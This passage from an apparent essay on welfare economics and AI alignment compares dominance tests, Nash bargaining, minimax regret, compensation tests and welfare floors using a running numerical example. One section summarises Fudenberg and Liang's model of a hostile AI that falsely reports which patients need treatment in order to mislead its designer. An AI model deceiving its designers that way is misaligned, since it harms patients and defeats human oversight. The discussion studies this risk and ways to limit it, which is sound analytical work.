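maximise g1 + g2 + g3, with every gain at least zero.

The answer is again p = 0.75, with gains of 2.75, 0 and 1, so the person with u2 gains nothing from the agreement. The rule treats a unit as worth the same under every objective, so doubling u2's numbers would change the answer to p = 0.2, where the person with u1 gains nothing.

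The programme for strict dominance instead maximises the smallest of g1, g2 and g3. The highest value this can reach is 1, at any p from 0.4 to 0.5. A common way to break the tie is to make the second-smallest gain as large as possible, which gives p = 4/9 and gains of 1.22, 1.22 and 1. This rule also needs comparable units, because without them the smallest gain can't be identified. It rules out lowering the smallest gain from 1 to 0.99 even if another objective would gain 100. It also protects whoever gains least from the change, who may already be the best-off person.

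Minimax regret, which Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, selects the lottery whose largest regret is smallest. The regret under an objective is the best gain available under it minus the gain the lottery gives. The best gains are 4 under u1 and 3 under u2, so the regrets are 5 − 5p and 4p. They are equal at p = 5/9, where both are 2.22 and the gains are 1.78 under u1, 0.78 under u2 and 1 under the third objective. The result changes if only lotteries that pass the dominance test count as available. The best gains then fall to 2.75 and 2.2, and p falls to about 0.51. Unless the decision-maker restricts the rule to passing lotteries, it may also select one that fails. If u1's numbers were four times as large, for example, it would give p = 0.83, where the gain under u2 is −0.33.

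Nash bargaining multiplies the gains and chooses the lottery with the largest product:

maximise (5p − 1)(3 − 4p) × 1.

The product is zero at p = 0.2 and p = 0.75 and peaks halfway between them, at p = 0.475, where the gains are 1.375, 1.1 and 1. Raising p slightly from there would increase u1's gain by the same percentage as it reduced u2's. Doubling u2's numbers doubles the product for every p, so the peak doesn't move.

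| Rule | What it compares across objectives | Share of A | Gains under u1, u2, u3 | Share of A if u2's numbers double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total among passing lotteries | Units of utility | 0.75 | 2.75, 0, 1 | 0.2 |
| Largest minimum gain | Sizes of gains | 0.4 to 0.5 | From 1, 1.4, 1 to 1.5, 1, 1 | 0.4 to 0.625 |
| Minimax regret | Sizes of shortfalls | 0.56 | 1.78, 0.78, 1 | 0.38 |
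| Nash bargaining | Percentage changes in gains | 0.475 | 1.375, 1.1, 1 | 0.475 |

John Nash proved in 1950 that, for two bargainers, maximising the product of their gains is the only rule that meets four conditions. No available option may be better for everyone than the one chosen, people in identical positions must gain equally, changing the units used to measure anyone's gains must not affect the choice, and removing options that were not chosen must not affect it either. The result extends to larger groups.

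Nash bargaining is the only one of the four rules that ignores the scale of each objective, but its result depends heavily on what happens if the talks fail. Suppose the person with u2 can credibly threaten to leave the person with u1 at −3 if there is no agreement. The gain under u1 is then 5p + 2, and the product of the two gains is largest at p = 0.175. The person with u1 ends up 0.125 worse off than today, yet this still counts as a fair bargain under the rule. Nash bargaining is therefore a better guide to what skilled negotiators might agree on than to what they deserve, unless there is an independent reason to accept the no-agreement outcome as the starting point.

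### When no lottery passes

If we replace B with the weaker plan, which loses 5 under u1 and gains 1 under each of u2 and u3, no mixture passes. Maximising the smallest gain then selects doing nothing, since every alternative involves a loss. Nash bargaining has no product of gains to maximise, so it also leaves the parties at the default.

The other two rules can still select a change, but only by accepting a loss under u2. A has the highest unrestricted total, a gain of 4, but lowers u2 by 1. Minimax regret gives a 60 per cent chance of A and a 40 per cent chance of doing nothing, with expected gains of 2.4, −0.6 and 0.6. It allows a loss under u2 because doing nothing would forgo a gain of 4 under u1. That trade is reasonable for one person unsure of their own goal, but someone with a separate interest in u2 may ask why another person's missed gain should count against them.

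The decision-maker may do better to look for new policies than for a cleverer rule. Suppose three people's utilities are in pounds, and A brings them £4, −£1 and £1. If the first person also pays the second £1.50, the three get £2.50, £0.50 and £1, and the combined policy passes the dominance test.

### Compensation that nobody pays

In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor argued that economists could recommend a change if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off. He considered it a political question whether the winners should actually pay. John Hicks supported the approach and later proposed the reverse test, whether the losers could profitably bribe the winners to give up the change. By Kaldor's test, A is an improvement even if the second person receives no compensation.

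Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941 that a change and its reversal can both pass. Suppose an economy can produce either 10 apples and 4 loaves or 4 apples and 10 loaves. Ann values an apple at 2 and a loaf at 1, and Ben values an apple at 1 and a loaf at 2.

| Output | Ann has | Ben has | Value to Ann | Value to Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 apples, 4 loaves | 2 apples | 8 apples, 4 loaves | 4 | 16 |
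| 4 apples, 10 loaves | 4 apples, 8 loaves | 2 loaves | 16 | 4 |

Moving from the first row to the second hurts Ben, but it passes Kaldor's test because Ann could compensate him. If she gave him her 8 loaves and kept the 4 apples, that would leave her with 8 and him with 20, so both would be better off than in the first row. Moving from the second row back to the first also passes. If Ben gave Ann his 8 apples and kept the 4 loaves, that would leave her with 20 and him with 8, so both would be better off than in the second row.

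The contradiction arises because the test compares what people have now with a division of goods that nobody carries out. If Ann really hands over the loaves, her value rises from 4 to 8 and Ben's rises from 16 to 20. Going back could not then benefit both, because 10 apples and 4 loaves can give Ben at most 14 while Ann keeps her 8. The problem also disappears if the winners could pay in money and an extra pound is always worth the same to a given person, because the test then adds up gains in pounds.

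Scitovsky proposed accepting a change only if it passes the compensation test and its reversal fails. William Gorman showed in 1955 that this stricter test can still violate transitivity across a series of changes. Even where the test is consistent, the winners' ability to compensate the losers doesn't help losers who receive nothing. The test may be defensible as a standing policy if each person wins some decisions and loses others, but a group that loses repeatedly has no reason to accept it.

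### Policies that pay for themselves

A public programme usually has one obvious group of losers, the taxpayers who fund it. Hendren and Sprung-Keyser (2020), in *A Unified Welfare Analysis of Government Policies*, examined 133 policy changes in the United States over half a century to see what they cost the government in the end. Hendren and Sprung-Keyser included preschool spending, college subsidies, disability insurance, housing vouchers, food stamps and changes to top tax rates. They took existing estimates of each policy's causal effects and calculated its marginal value of public funds:

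MVPF = what recipients would be willing to pay for the policy ÷ its net cost to the government.

The net cost includes long-term effects on the budget. Suppose a programme costs $100, its recipients value it at $80, and they later pay $60 more in tax because they earn more. The net cost is $40 and the ratio is 2. If they instead pay $110 more in tax, the programme pays for itself and the government gains $10. The ratio is then infinite by convention.

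Many investments in the health and education of low-income children did so. Hendren and Sprung-Keyser found high ratios for policies aimed at children of all ages. Policies for adults generally had ratios between 0.5 and 2, and higher ones mainly when the adults' children also benefited. In 2024 they and two co-authors applied the method to 96 American climate policies. Subsidies for wind power and home solar panels generally had ratios above 2, while most other subsidies had ratios around 1.

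These results make it plausible that some large policies pass something close to the dominance test, but they do not show how often policies do so. The 133 policies are ones that researchers had been able to evaluate, not a random sample of government policies, and some of the estimates are imprecise. A policy that pays for itself can also make some people worse off. The people who pay the initial tax may not be those who benefit when revenue rises decades later. Graduates of a subsidised course may take jobs that others would have got. Willingness to pay is added up across recipients, so the total can hide a loss to some of them. And if the admissible set includes an objective that counts inequality as bad in itself, a tax cut for high earners can fail the test even if it raises revenue.

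When policies do have a net cost, comparing their ratios shows how much one group would gain for each dollar of benefit another lost. Moving $1 of net spending from a programme with a ratio of 1 to one with a ratio of 2 takes $1 of benefit from the first programme's beneficiaries and gives $2 to the second's. Anyone who values a dollar to the second group at more than half a dollar to the first should approve. Chicago Policy Review's *When Public Spending on Social Policies is Fiscally Responsible* gives the example of a cut in the top tax rate that has a higher ratio than cash transfers to disabled children. The higher ratio does not show which policy is better, and the measure is most useful for comparing policies with the same beneficiaries.

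### Total welfare with a floor

Choosing the passing mixture with the highest total, as above, is a special case of maximising a weighted total while keeping every person above a chosen floor. The floor may be zero, a small loss, or the highest minimum that anyone can guarantee. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to AI systems whose decisions affect many people.

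They measure a person's welfare against a system that chooses at random between two responses. If someone values the first response 2 units more than the second and the system picks it 75 per cent of the time, that person gains 2 × (0.75 − 0.5) = 0.5. They assume that everyone's utility is a weighted sum of the same measured features. They call the amounts of each feature that a system delivers beyond random choice its impact, and each person's welfare is a weighted sum of these amounts. The possible impacts form a convex set, so finding the best system above the floors is a linear programme like those used for the dominance test.

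Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that a floor works like extra weight for the people it protects. In the running example, equal weights and a floor of zero give p = 0.75. The same lottery maximises g1 + 1.25 · g2 + g3, because with that weight on u2 every lottery between A and B scores 3.75. The extra 0.25 is the rate at which the equally weighted total rises as the floor is lowered. Lowering the floor from 0 to −0.5 would raise that total by 0.125, with p = 0.875.

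A floor can also vary with the benefit to others. In the first version of the paper, Wojtowicz and colleagues describe a public-spirit rule, under which a person accepts a loss if

(1 − γ) × the person's loss ≤ γ × the average gain.

At γ = 0, no loss is acceptable. In the example, A lowers u2 by 1 and brings an average gain of 4/3, so A becomes acceptable once γ reaches 3/7. The formula makes the required sacrifice explicit, but it needs comparable units and a reason for choosing γ.

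Wojtowicz and colleagues examined whom different methods harm, using the estimated preferences of 2,387 people who had compared chatbot responses. Some people were worse off than with random responses under each of three methods: maximizing total welfare, the usual training on everyone's pooled comparisons, and a random dictatorship, which follows one randomly chosen person. Welfare floors prevented this, but average welfare fell as the floors rose, and most of the drop came from protecting a small number of people. An error in estimating one of those people's preferences could therefore substantially reduce everyone else's welfare. Random responses are also a low standard, since a person can do better than random and still be worse off than with the chatbot they used before.

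The random dictatorship has the advantage that nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. In the running example it gives p = 0.5 if the person with u3, who is indifferent, tosses a coin. Under the other rules, people can gain by lying. If the person with u2 claims that A would lower their utility by 2 instead of 1, Nash bargaining lowers p to 0.4, and their true gain rises from 1.1 to 1.4. But a random dictatorship doesn't account for how strongly people feel. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that its total welfare can be an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible, as when a large majority with a slight preference outvotes a minority with much at stake, though they did not find this pattern in their data. A random dictatorship can also fail the dominance test. If the weaker plan replaces B, an even lottery lowers u1 by 0.5.

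### Ranking a policy by how many others it beats

*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) uses ranks to avoid comparing units between people. Policies that include lotteries are too numerous to list, so the paper treats the set of policies as a solid shape and measures volumes. For an AI system acting over many steps, each point in the shape records how often a policy leads to each combination of situation and action. A person's rank for a policy is the share of the shape's volume made up of policies the person likes no better than that one.

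In the running example, the policies form a triangle with A, B and doing nothing at its corners. Alamdari and colleagues call a policy q-quantile fair if everyone ranks it at least as high as a share q of all policies, and they look for the policy with the highest q. By this standard the best policy is the lottery with p = 0.49, which u1 and u2 both rank above 68 per cent of the triangle, and doubling u2's numbers doesn't change this result.

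Some policy always achieves a q of at least 1/e, or about 37 per cent, however many people there are. The policy at the shape's centre of mass does so, because any flat cut through that point leaves at least 1/e of the volume on each side. Everyone therefore finds at least that share of policies no better than the central one. For a triangle, the guarantee is 4/9.

A related proposal gives each person a limited veto. A group with x per cent of the people can block x per cent of the policies, measured by volume, so each of three people can in effect rule out a third. This avoids the full vetoes of Weymark's oligarchies but gives the default no special protection. With the weaker plan in place of B, the highest-q policy follows each plan about 35 per cent of the time and does nothing otherwise. It ranks near the middle on all three objectives, at 49 per cent, even though it scores 0.3 lower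 than the status quo on u1. The ranks also depend on which other policies are available. If doing nothing were unavailable, the triangle would shrink to the line between A and B, and the fairest lottery would have p = 0.5 instead of 0.49.

Alamdari and colleagues tested these rules in a simulation where an inspector can visit only one of five warehouses at a time. In one version, five people each cared about a different warehouse, and the researchers gave their penalties random scales. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is zero when everyone does equally well relative to their own best and worst outcomes. The index was 0.44 when they maximised total reward, 0.29 when they maximised the lowest reward, and 0.02 when they used quantile fairness. This is strong evidence for using ranks when the scales mean nothing, but if a person's penalties are large because an incident would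 hurt them more, ignoring scale discards information that matters.

Some of the voting rules are hard to compute, and Alamdari and colleagues expect to need better algorithms for problems with more than thousands of people, situations or actions. They also conjecture that any reasonable rule of this kind leaves some room for strategic misreporting.

### Weighing the best case against the worst

A different rule, which Leonid Hurwicz proposed in 1951, considers only a policy's best and worst results:

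maximise η × worst result + (1 − η) × best result.

The weight η runs from 0 to 1 and is higher for more cautious people. In the running example, A's results range from −1 to 4 and the even lottery's from 1 to 1.5. The rule selects A if η is below 5/9 and the even lottery if η is above 5/9. The rule makes most sense when the objectives are guesses at one goal, since people with separate interests do not share a best case.

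*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) applies the rule to a designer who does not know whether an AI shares their objective. The AI helps decide which patients to treat. Treating someone who benefits is worth 1, treating someone who doesn't is worth −1, and treating nobody is worth 0. Each design has a best-case payoff, when the AI and the unknown facts are both favourable to the designer, and a worst-case payoff, when both are unfavourable. The *risk-reward frontier* consists of the payoff pairs that no other design dominates.

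Suppose the designer knows that 40 per cent of patients would benefit from treatment. In the 2025 model, the AI reports how patients' attributes relate to their need for treatment. A hostile AI can falsely report that most of the healthy 60 per cent need it, so the designer treats that whole group and gets −0.6. In the 2026 version, Fudenberg and Liang let the designer fix the share of patients treated. If the designer fixes it at 40 per cent, the worst result is −0.4 and the best is 0.4.

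They prove that no way of using the AI has a better worst case than ignoring it, and that any use that improves the best case makes the worst case worse. Every useful form of delegation therefore fails the dominance test if both cases count as objectives, and the designer must decide how much risk to accept. If the AI can use any information, each unit gained in the best case lowers the worst case by one unit, so a designer with η above 1/2 should ignore the AI.

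Restricting what the AI knows can improve these terms. Suppose 4/9 of patients would benefit and η = 5/8. With unrestricted data and a treatment rate of 4/9, the payoffs are 4/9 and −4/9, and the weighted result is −1/9, worse than treating nobody. The designer could instead treat 1/6 of patients and use only data that never identify a group with less than a 1/3 chance of benefiting. A third of the patients chosen by a hostile AI would then still benefit. The payoffs are 1/6 and −1/18, and the weighted result is 1/36, so the AI is now worth using.

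The best restriction depends on the default. If most patients would not benefit, the data may be used to identify those who clearly would, but not to single out those whom treatment would clearly harm. If most would benefit, the reverse holds. A designer who becomes more cautious should stop relying on the AI first for the groups whose average chance of benefiting is furthest from one half. If the success rates are 1/10 for patients over 75, 7/10 for those aged 40 to 75 and 4/9 for those aged 18 to 39, the designer should withdraw it first for the oldest group, then for the middle group, and last for the youngest.

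Fudenberg and Liang consider only an AI that is completely aligned or completely hostile, which may exaggerate the danger from an AI whose objective is only partly wrong. They also assume that the designer can enforce limits on how informative the data are. If a variable that seems harmless reveals more about patients than the designer believes, the true worst case is worse than the calculated one.

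## How the verdict changes when objectives are added or removed

All the rules for choosing among policies take the admissible set as given, but the result often depends on which objectives the set includes. With all three objectives in the running example, neither policy A nor policy B passes the dominance test, although some lotteries between them do. If u2 is removed, A passes on its own, because its only loss is under u2. B passes if u1 is removed instead.

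### Larger sets rank fewer pairs

Suppose every objective in a set S also belongs to a larger set T. If policy P weakly dominates policy Q relative to T, then P has at least as much expected utility as Q under every objective in T, and therefore under every objective in S. The same argument works for strict dominance. Adding objectives can therefore only remove verdicts of weak or strict dominance, and dropping objectives can only add them.

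Adding an objective can create an ordinary dominance verdict only between two policies that tied under every earlier objective. Ordinary dominance requires a gain under at least one objective as well as no loss under any, and the new objective may supply that gain. If u3 were the only admissible objective, A and B would tie at 1. Adding u1 breaks the tie in A's favor, so A dominates B. Adding u2 as well removes that verdict.

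Sen's partial comparisons apply the same principle to weights. Let k be the worth of one unit of u2 in units of u1, and let u1 and u3 share a unit. Each value of k then gives one objective, u1 + k · u2 + u3, under which A scores 5 − k and B scores 3k. If any non-negative weights on the three objectives are allowed, nothing in the example ranks above anything else. Narrower ranges settle more:

| Range allowed for k | A's score | B's score | Verdicts that hold throughout the range |
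|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 10 | −5 to 4.9 | 0.3 to 30 | B beats doing nothing |
| 0.5 to 2 | 3 to 4.5 | 1.5 to 6 | A and B both beat doing nothing |
| 0.5 to 1 | 4 to 4.5 | 1.5 to 3 | A beats B, and B beats doing nothing |

Each row keeps the verdicts of the row above and adds to them. It is enough to check the two ends of a range, because every objective in between is a weighted average of them. The ranking in the last row is complete even though k is still uncertain by a factor of two, which illustrates Sen's point that a complete ranking does not require exact comparisons between people. But an analyst who wants A to win can get that result by stopping the range at 1 instead of 2.

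### A fourth objective

Adding an objective doesn't change the verdict if it is a non-negative weighted sum of the existing ones, up to a constant. Suppose we add u4, which is not such a sum and values doing nothing at 0, A at −1 and B at 0.1. A lottery that picks A with probability p and B otherwise gains 0.1 − 1.1p under u4, so p can be at most 1/11. But u1 requires p to be at least 0.2, so no lottery between A and B passes. Adding some chance of doing nothing doesn't help, because it shrinks the gains and losses without changing their signs.

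Weights of 1 on u1, 5 on u4 and 0 on the others confirm the result. A scores 4 − 5 = −1 and B scores −1 + 0.5 = −0.5, so doing nothing ranks above both plans and every lottery between them.

The person with u4 would welcome B. But for these policies, u4 = −(29/110)u1 − (6/110)u2. This exactly reverses one possible compromise between the first two people, so any change that benefits one of them without hurting the other lowers u4.

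Adding policies has the opposite effect, since a longer list can only make it easier to find one that passes. If the four utilities are in pounds, the expected gains at p = 0.2 are £0, £2.20, £1 and −£0.12. Combining the policy with a £0.12 payment from the second person to the fourth creates a new policy that passes.

### Allowing small losses

A decision-maker who cannot arrange a payment might tolerate the loss. If u4 is allowed to fall by 0.12, the lottery with p = 0.2 passes again. If each of the four objectives is allowed to fall by 0.1, only lotteries with p from 0.18 to about 0.182 pass.

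These figures depend on the scale of u4. Multiplying its numbers by 10 leaves its rankings unchanged, but the loss at p = 0.2 becomes 1.2 and the lottery exceeds the tolerance. Dividing them by 10 reduces the loss from A to 0.1, so a tolerance of 0.12 removes u4's influence altogether. Stating the tolerance as a percentage doesn't avoid the problem, as the 98 per cent margin for non-obstruction showed. One could instead measure losses as a percentage of the difference between u4's values for the best and worst options. In the example, a loss of 0.12 is 11 per cent of that difference, but adding a plan worth −11 under u4 reduces it to about 1 per cent, and a tolerance of 5 per cent then allows a loss that it previously ruled out.

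Losses within the tolerance also add up. Ten changes that each make the same person 0.1 worse off may all be within the limit, but together they make that person 1 worse off. A decision-maker who wants to prevent this has to keep a running total of losses for each objective instead of resetting the allowance after each change.

### Why people would overstate their objections

Whoever can add an objective gains a veto. The fourth person loses 0.42 if u4 is left out and the others settle on the Nash bargaining lottery, with p = 0.475, but loses nothing if u4 counts, because the status quo then stays. The veto is worth more if payments are allowed. The lottery at p = 0.2 costs the fourth person £0.12, but the second and third people together gain £3.20 from it, so the fourth could demand almost £3.20 for agreeing to it.

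People already in the set can use the same tactic. If the person with u2 claims that A would leave them 12 worse off instead of 1, the only lottery that appears to pass is p = 0.2. Their true gain from it is 2.2, the most they can get from any lottery that passes under u1. If instead the person with u1 claims that B would leave them 12 worse off, only p = 0.75 appears to pass, and their true gain is 2.75. If both exaggerate, no lottery appears to pass and neither gains anything.

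This is a danger only when the objectives come from people who benefit from the result. If they are an analyst's guesses at one person's goal, nobody gains by inventing an extreme one. A careless guess can still block every policy, because it counts as much in the test as the most plausible guess in the set.

### A person whom no AI can satisfy

A larger population is more likely to include someone whose objective blocks everything. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Thomas Cederborg considers proposals for a powerful AI that would act on the combined wishes of all humanity. One is a version of Eliezer Yudkowsky's *coherent extrapolated volition*, which is based on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Each person has a delegate, and the delegates negotiate assuming that a random draw will settle any vote, so the fallback is close to a random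 dictatorship.

Cederborg argues that this fallback rewards people for wanting to hurt others. Suppose the draw selects one of 100 people, and everyone gets 10 unless it selects Bill, in which case each of the others gets −100. Without an agreement, the others each expect 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9, so they will concede little to Bill. But if Bill's wish would instead leave each of them at −100,000, they expect −990.1 and have reason to accept almost any terms he offers. Nobody has a reason to misreport their wishes when a random dictatorship makes the decision, but using it as a threat point gives an advantage to people who are malicious or, if others cannot check their wishes, pretend to be.

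One proposed repair lets the delegates vote only for Pareto improvements over having no AI, so that nobody can threaten the others with torture. Cederborg answers that no such improvement exists for a population of billions. In his example, Bob believes that a powerful AI would have a duty to punish heretics, and that a world whose fate depends on an AI that neglects this duty is worse than a world without AI. Bob considers Dave a heretic. Dave would be worse off than without AI if the AI punished him, and Bob would consider the outcome worse than no AI if it didn't, so these two people are enough to leave the delegates with no options to vote for.

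Hostility alone doesn't rule out a Pareto improvement. Suppose nine heretics and one fanatic have 20 cakes to divide. Each heretic cares only about their own cake, while the fanatic's utility is the number of cakes he receives minus the number the heretics receive. If each heretic gets one cake and the fanatic gets eleven, every heretic gains 1 and the fanatic gains 11 − 9 = 2. If the fanatic minded each heretic's cake a hundred times as much, he would still accept a division that gave each heretic a fiftieth of a cake. As long as enough cake for himself would make up for what the heretics receive, an improvement exists, though it may be very unfair.

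Bob will not accept an AI that spares heretics in exchange for other benefits. He considers such an AI unethical whatever else it does, just as a murderer remains a murderer after a lifetime of good works. He might change his mind on learning more, but the argument requires only one person on Earth who would not. His view is also consistent with expected utility theory. For example, he might value an AI that punishes heretics at 1, no AI at 0 and an AI that spares them at −1.

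Cederborg's argument has a gap, because its conclusion also depends on heretics having more to lose from punishment than they could gain from the AI. With those numbers, Bob would accept a lottery only if it gave at least an even chance of the punishing AI. If Dave values being spared at 10 and being punished at −100, he would accept a chance of at most 1/11, so they cannot agree. But if Dave valued being spared at more than 100, an even chance would be a Pareto improvement. The test would then approve a lottery that gives Dave an even chance of being punished, which does little to recommend the test.

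Other rules have their own weaknesses. If an AI always chooses the option that wins every pairwise vote, a united majority of 51 per cent with a slight wish to harm the other 49 per cent gets its way. Adding up utilities can let one person with an extreme objective impose a policy, whereas the dominance test would only let them block one. Suppose the AI rescales everyone's utilities to have the same variance across a million options. Someone who values one option at 1 and all the rest at 0 has a standard deviation of about 0.001, so after rescaling that option is about 1,000 units better than any other. For someone who values half the options at 1 and half at 0, the difference between a good and a bad option is only 2 units. The first person can outvote almost 500 others who all consider that option bad.

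### How far more resources would help

Drexler (2018), in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, is more optimistic about agreement. He expects advanced AI to multiply what the economy can produce, perhaps a thousandfold, and argues that people would then have much less reason to fight over shares. Take two parties who each start with half of all resources. The table shows what each ends up with as a multiple of its present holding:

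| Growth in total resources | Either party after an equal split | A party that takes 90 per cent | The party left with 10 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| 1,000-fold | 1,000 | 1,800 | 200 |

If total resources grow by 50 per cent, a party whose share falls from half to a tenth is much worse off than before. If they grow a thousandfold, the same party has 200 times what it started with, so even a very unequal division is a Pareto improvement in resources.

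The incentive to grab the larger share also weakens. Drexler measures utility by the logarithm of resources, so each doubling is worth the same. In base 10, an equal split after thousandfold growth is a gain of 3, and taking 90 per cent is a gain of 3.26. If a failed attempt to take 90 per cent leaves a party where it started, an 8 per cent risk of failure is enough to make the attempt not worthwhile. After growth of 50 per cent, the gains are 0.18 and 0.43, and the attempt is worthwhile unless the risk exceeds 59 per cent.

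In a later essay of the same title, Drexler adds that the parties must see the whole expansion as a single decision. A thousandfold increase is equivalent to about 17 successive increases of 50 per cent, and parties who look only one step ahead face the stronger temptation at every step. But he thinks the logarithm overstates the value of more wealth to people who are already rich, because most people care far more about doubling an income of $100,000 than about receiving $200 million instead of $100 million.

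More resources cannot satisfy every objective. If two people each care only about being richer than the other, one's gain is the other's loss at any level of wealth. Drexler thinks abundance somewhat eases such rivalry, since everyone can have a high standard of living despite large differences in wealth, but he accepts that the desire for power over others "remains problematic". More resources also cannot satisfy someone who, like Bob, objects to what an AI fails to do, or someone who values a way of life that rapid growth would end. Drexler also leaves aside the upheaval that such technology would bring in any case.

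He claims only that almost everyone could gain, which is compatible with Cederborg's claim that somebody would lose. Together, the two claims suggest that growth can settle many disputes over resources but cannot satisfy a test that gives every person on Earth a veto. Anyone using the test at that scale must exclude some objectives, tolerate some losses or accept less than full agreement.

### Combining rival sets

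People who disagree about which objectives to admit may each propose a set. Suppose one panel of advisers lists u1, u2 and u3, and another lists u1 and u4. The decision-maker could combine the lists in several ways:

| Rule | What counts | Share of A in lotteries that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Union | Every objective on either list | None |
| Intersection | Only u1 | Above 0.2 |
| Sums | Each objective on the first list added to each on the second | 0.23 to 0.61 |
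| Three-quarters agreement | No loss under at least three of the four objectives | 0 to 0.09, and 0.2 to 0.75 |

Under the union of the two lists, one policy weakly dominates another exactly when it does so on both lists, so each panel can veto the other's recommendations. In their work on incomplete preferences, Danan and colleagues use the union to extend Harsanyi's theorem to infinitely many people. They treat the whole population as one individual who holds everyone's utility functions.

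Far more policies pass under the intersection, including A, even though neither panel ranks A above doing nothing. The intersection also depends on how the panels word their lists. If one panel lists u1 and u2 and the other lists only u1 + u2, the lists share no objective, even though adding u1 + u2 to the first list would not change any of that panel's verdicts. It is better to add to each list all the weighted sums it implies before comparing the two.

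The third rule adds utilities across panels instead of counting objectives separately. At p = 0.5, u4 loses 0.45, but u1, u2 and u3 gain 1.5, 1 and 1, so the combined change is positive for every pair of objectives with one from each panel's list. One panel's gain can outweigh the other's loss, provided the two panels' units are comparable. If the second panel's numbers count four times as much, no lottery passes.

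*Aggregating sets of von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities* (Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, 2013) examines which rules of this kind can work for every list of sets of utility functions. It imposes Pareto indifference and a version of Arrow's independence condition that uses utility values instead of rankings. When each person has a single utility function, these conditions allow only a weighted sum with fixed weights, plus a constant.

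There are more ways to combine people's values when each person has a set of possible values instead of a single one. Danan and colleagues show this with two people who each value a policy somewhere between 0 and 1. Adding their values gives society a range from 0 to 2. Another rule doubles the sum and then subtracts the sum, but it chooses the values in the two sums separately, so its range is −2 to 4. The two rules agree whenever each person's value is known exactly. Of all the rules Danan and colleagues study, ordinary weighted sums leave the least undecided about society's utility, though they don't always reduce it to a single function.

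There is also a danger that the decision-maker drops an objective on which the panels agree. Someone who uses only u2 + u4 takes one objective from each list and satisfies the Pareto condition in Danan and colleagues' version of Harsanyi's theorem. B then scores 3.1 and passes, although both panels list u1 and B is a loss under u1. Kurata and Nakamura's Pareto* condition prevents this, because it implies that the decision-maker must keep every objective that everybody lists, up to a change of zero and unit. The union and the sums meet this condition, but the intersection does not, because it ranks A above doing nothing when neither panel does.

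When panels have no objective in common, the planner can still add their objectives together. This avoids the problem Nakamura found for beliefs, where a planner may have to ignore somebody completely.

### Agreement from a stated share

If only three-quarters of the objectives must agree, neither u4 nor any other single objective can veto a policy. The even lottery passes because it is a loss only under u4, and B passes because it is a loss only under u1. A lottery with p = 0.15 fails because it is a loss under both. The decision-maker may therefore adopt B, or a lottery that gives A a 20 per cent chance, but some mixtures of the two fail. This cannot happen under full dominance, because any mixture of passing policies also passes.

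A share also depends on how people count the objectives. Adding two near copies of u4 leaves only three of six objectives supporting the even lottery, so it fails. A faction can also get its way by submitting several slightly different averages of its members' objectives, even though these would not change a verdict under full dominance. Giving each objective a weight before counting would prevent this, but someone has to set the weights. The rule also ignores the size of a loss, so it does not protect an objective in the outvoted quarter from disaster.

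If too small a share of the objectives is enough to rank one option above another, the rankings can form a cycle. As in Eckersley's result on uncertain rankings, no objective can support every step of a cycle, so in a cycle of m options, at least 1/m of the objectives must fail to support some step. Requiring a share above two-thirds therefore rules out cycles among three options, and requiring one above nine-tenths rules them out among ten. As the number of options increases, the share needed to rule out cycles approaches unanimity.

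### The cost of a long list

Long lists also take time to discuss. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, calculates how much communication people and AI systems need before they agree on how well each objective is being met. They start with different beliefs and exchange messages until their estimates differ by at most ε with probability above 1 − δ. For M objectives, N participants and at most D possible states of the world per objective, the number of messages required is at most proportional to

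M · N² · D + M³ · N⁷ / (ε² · δ²).

In the method behind this formula, each informative message rules out some states for at least one participant. The first term covers the messages needed to reach beliefs that could have come from a shared starting point, and the second covers the remaining discussion. D can be enormous, since 40 yes-or-no facts give about a trillion states.

Nayebi also proves that some problems require a number of bits at least proportional to M · N² · log(1/ε), whatever method the participants use, because every pair must exchange information about every objective. Doubling both the objectives and the participants multiplies this minimum by eight. These are worst cases in which each objective involves separate information, so closely related objectives may require fewer bits. The result concerns agreement on estimates, and two people can agree exactly on what A would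 do under u2 but still disagree about whether u2 should count.

Nayebi (2026), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, concludes from this work that designers should settle on a small set of values, and proposes five: deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding large or irreversible effects, and doing the assigned task. The system adds them up with weights so unequal that no gain on the task can justify disabling the switch. This makes them a single objective, so none has a veto as it would in the dominance test. Dropping an objective from a list used in that test can only make it easier for a policy to pass. A shorter list may therefore shorten the discussion by leaving out the one objective under which the policy does harm.

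In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) give a reason to want a larger and more varied set. They consider a user who consults several AI models, none of which shares her goals, and assume that her utility function is close to a weighted sum of theirs:

|w1·U1 + … + wk·Uk + c − u| ≤ ε for every action and state of the world,

where u is her utility function, U1 to Uk are the models', no weight is negative and the weights add up to at most 1. This is the earlier condition for a harmless addition, with a margin of error. If one policy is at least as good as another under all the models' functions, it can be at most 2ε worse for the user.

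Their example is a doctor whose AI advisers each favour both good treatment and their sponsor's drugs. If every relevant drug company sponsors an adviser and the biases cancel out, the average of the advisers' utilities equals the doctor's, even though each adviser alone may be badly biased. In experiments on ethical judgements and film ratings, the researchers reworded one prompt to create up to 100 artificial evaluators. The best weighted combination matched the original evaluator substantially better than any single artificial evaluator. They found a similar pattern when they used language models' answers to approximate people's answers to opinion polls.

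Collina and colleagues prove that competition between the models' providers can serve the user almost as well as a perfectly aligned model would, without making her wait for the models to agree. In the version with the fewest assumptions, she tests each model and uses only the one that does best for her. Adding a model with new biases can only make it easier to approximate her goals with a weighted sum. Under the dominance test, the same addition would make the models' unanimous verdicts more reliable for her but also rarer.

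## Who decides which objectives are admissible

We cannot tell from the numbers alone whether u4 should have a veto. The fourth person might own land that plan A would flood, or might resent the first two people and dislike whatever pleases them. Either motive could produce a value of −1 for A and 0.1 for B. Most people would want to count the first objection and ignore the second. To do that, they need to know why the fourth person objects and have a reason for disqualifying some motives.

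### Malice and envy

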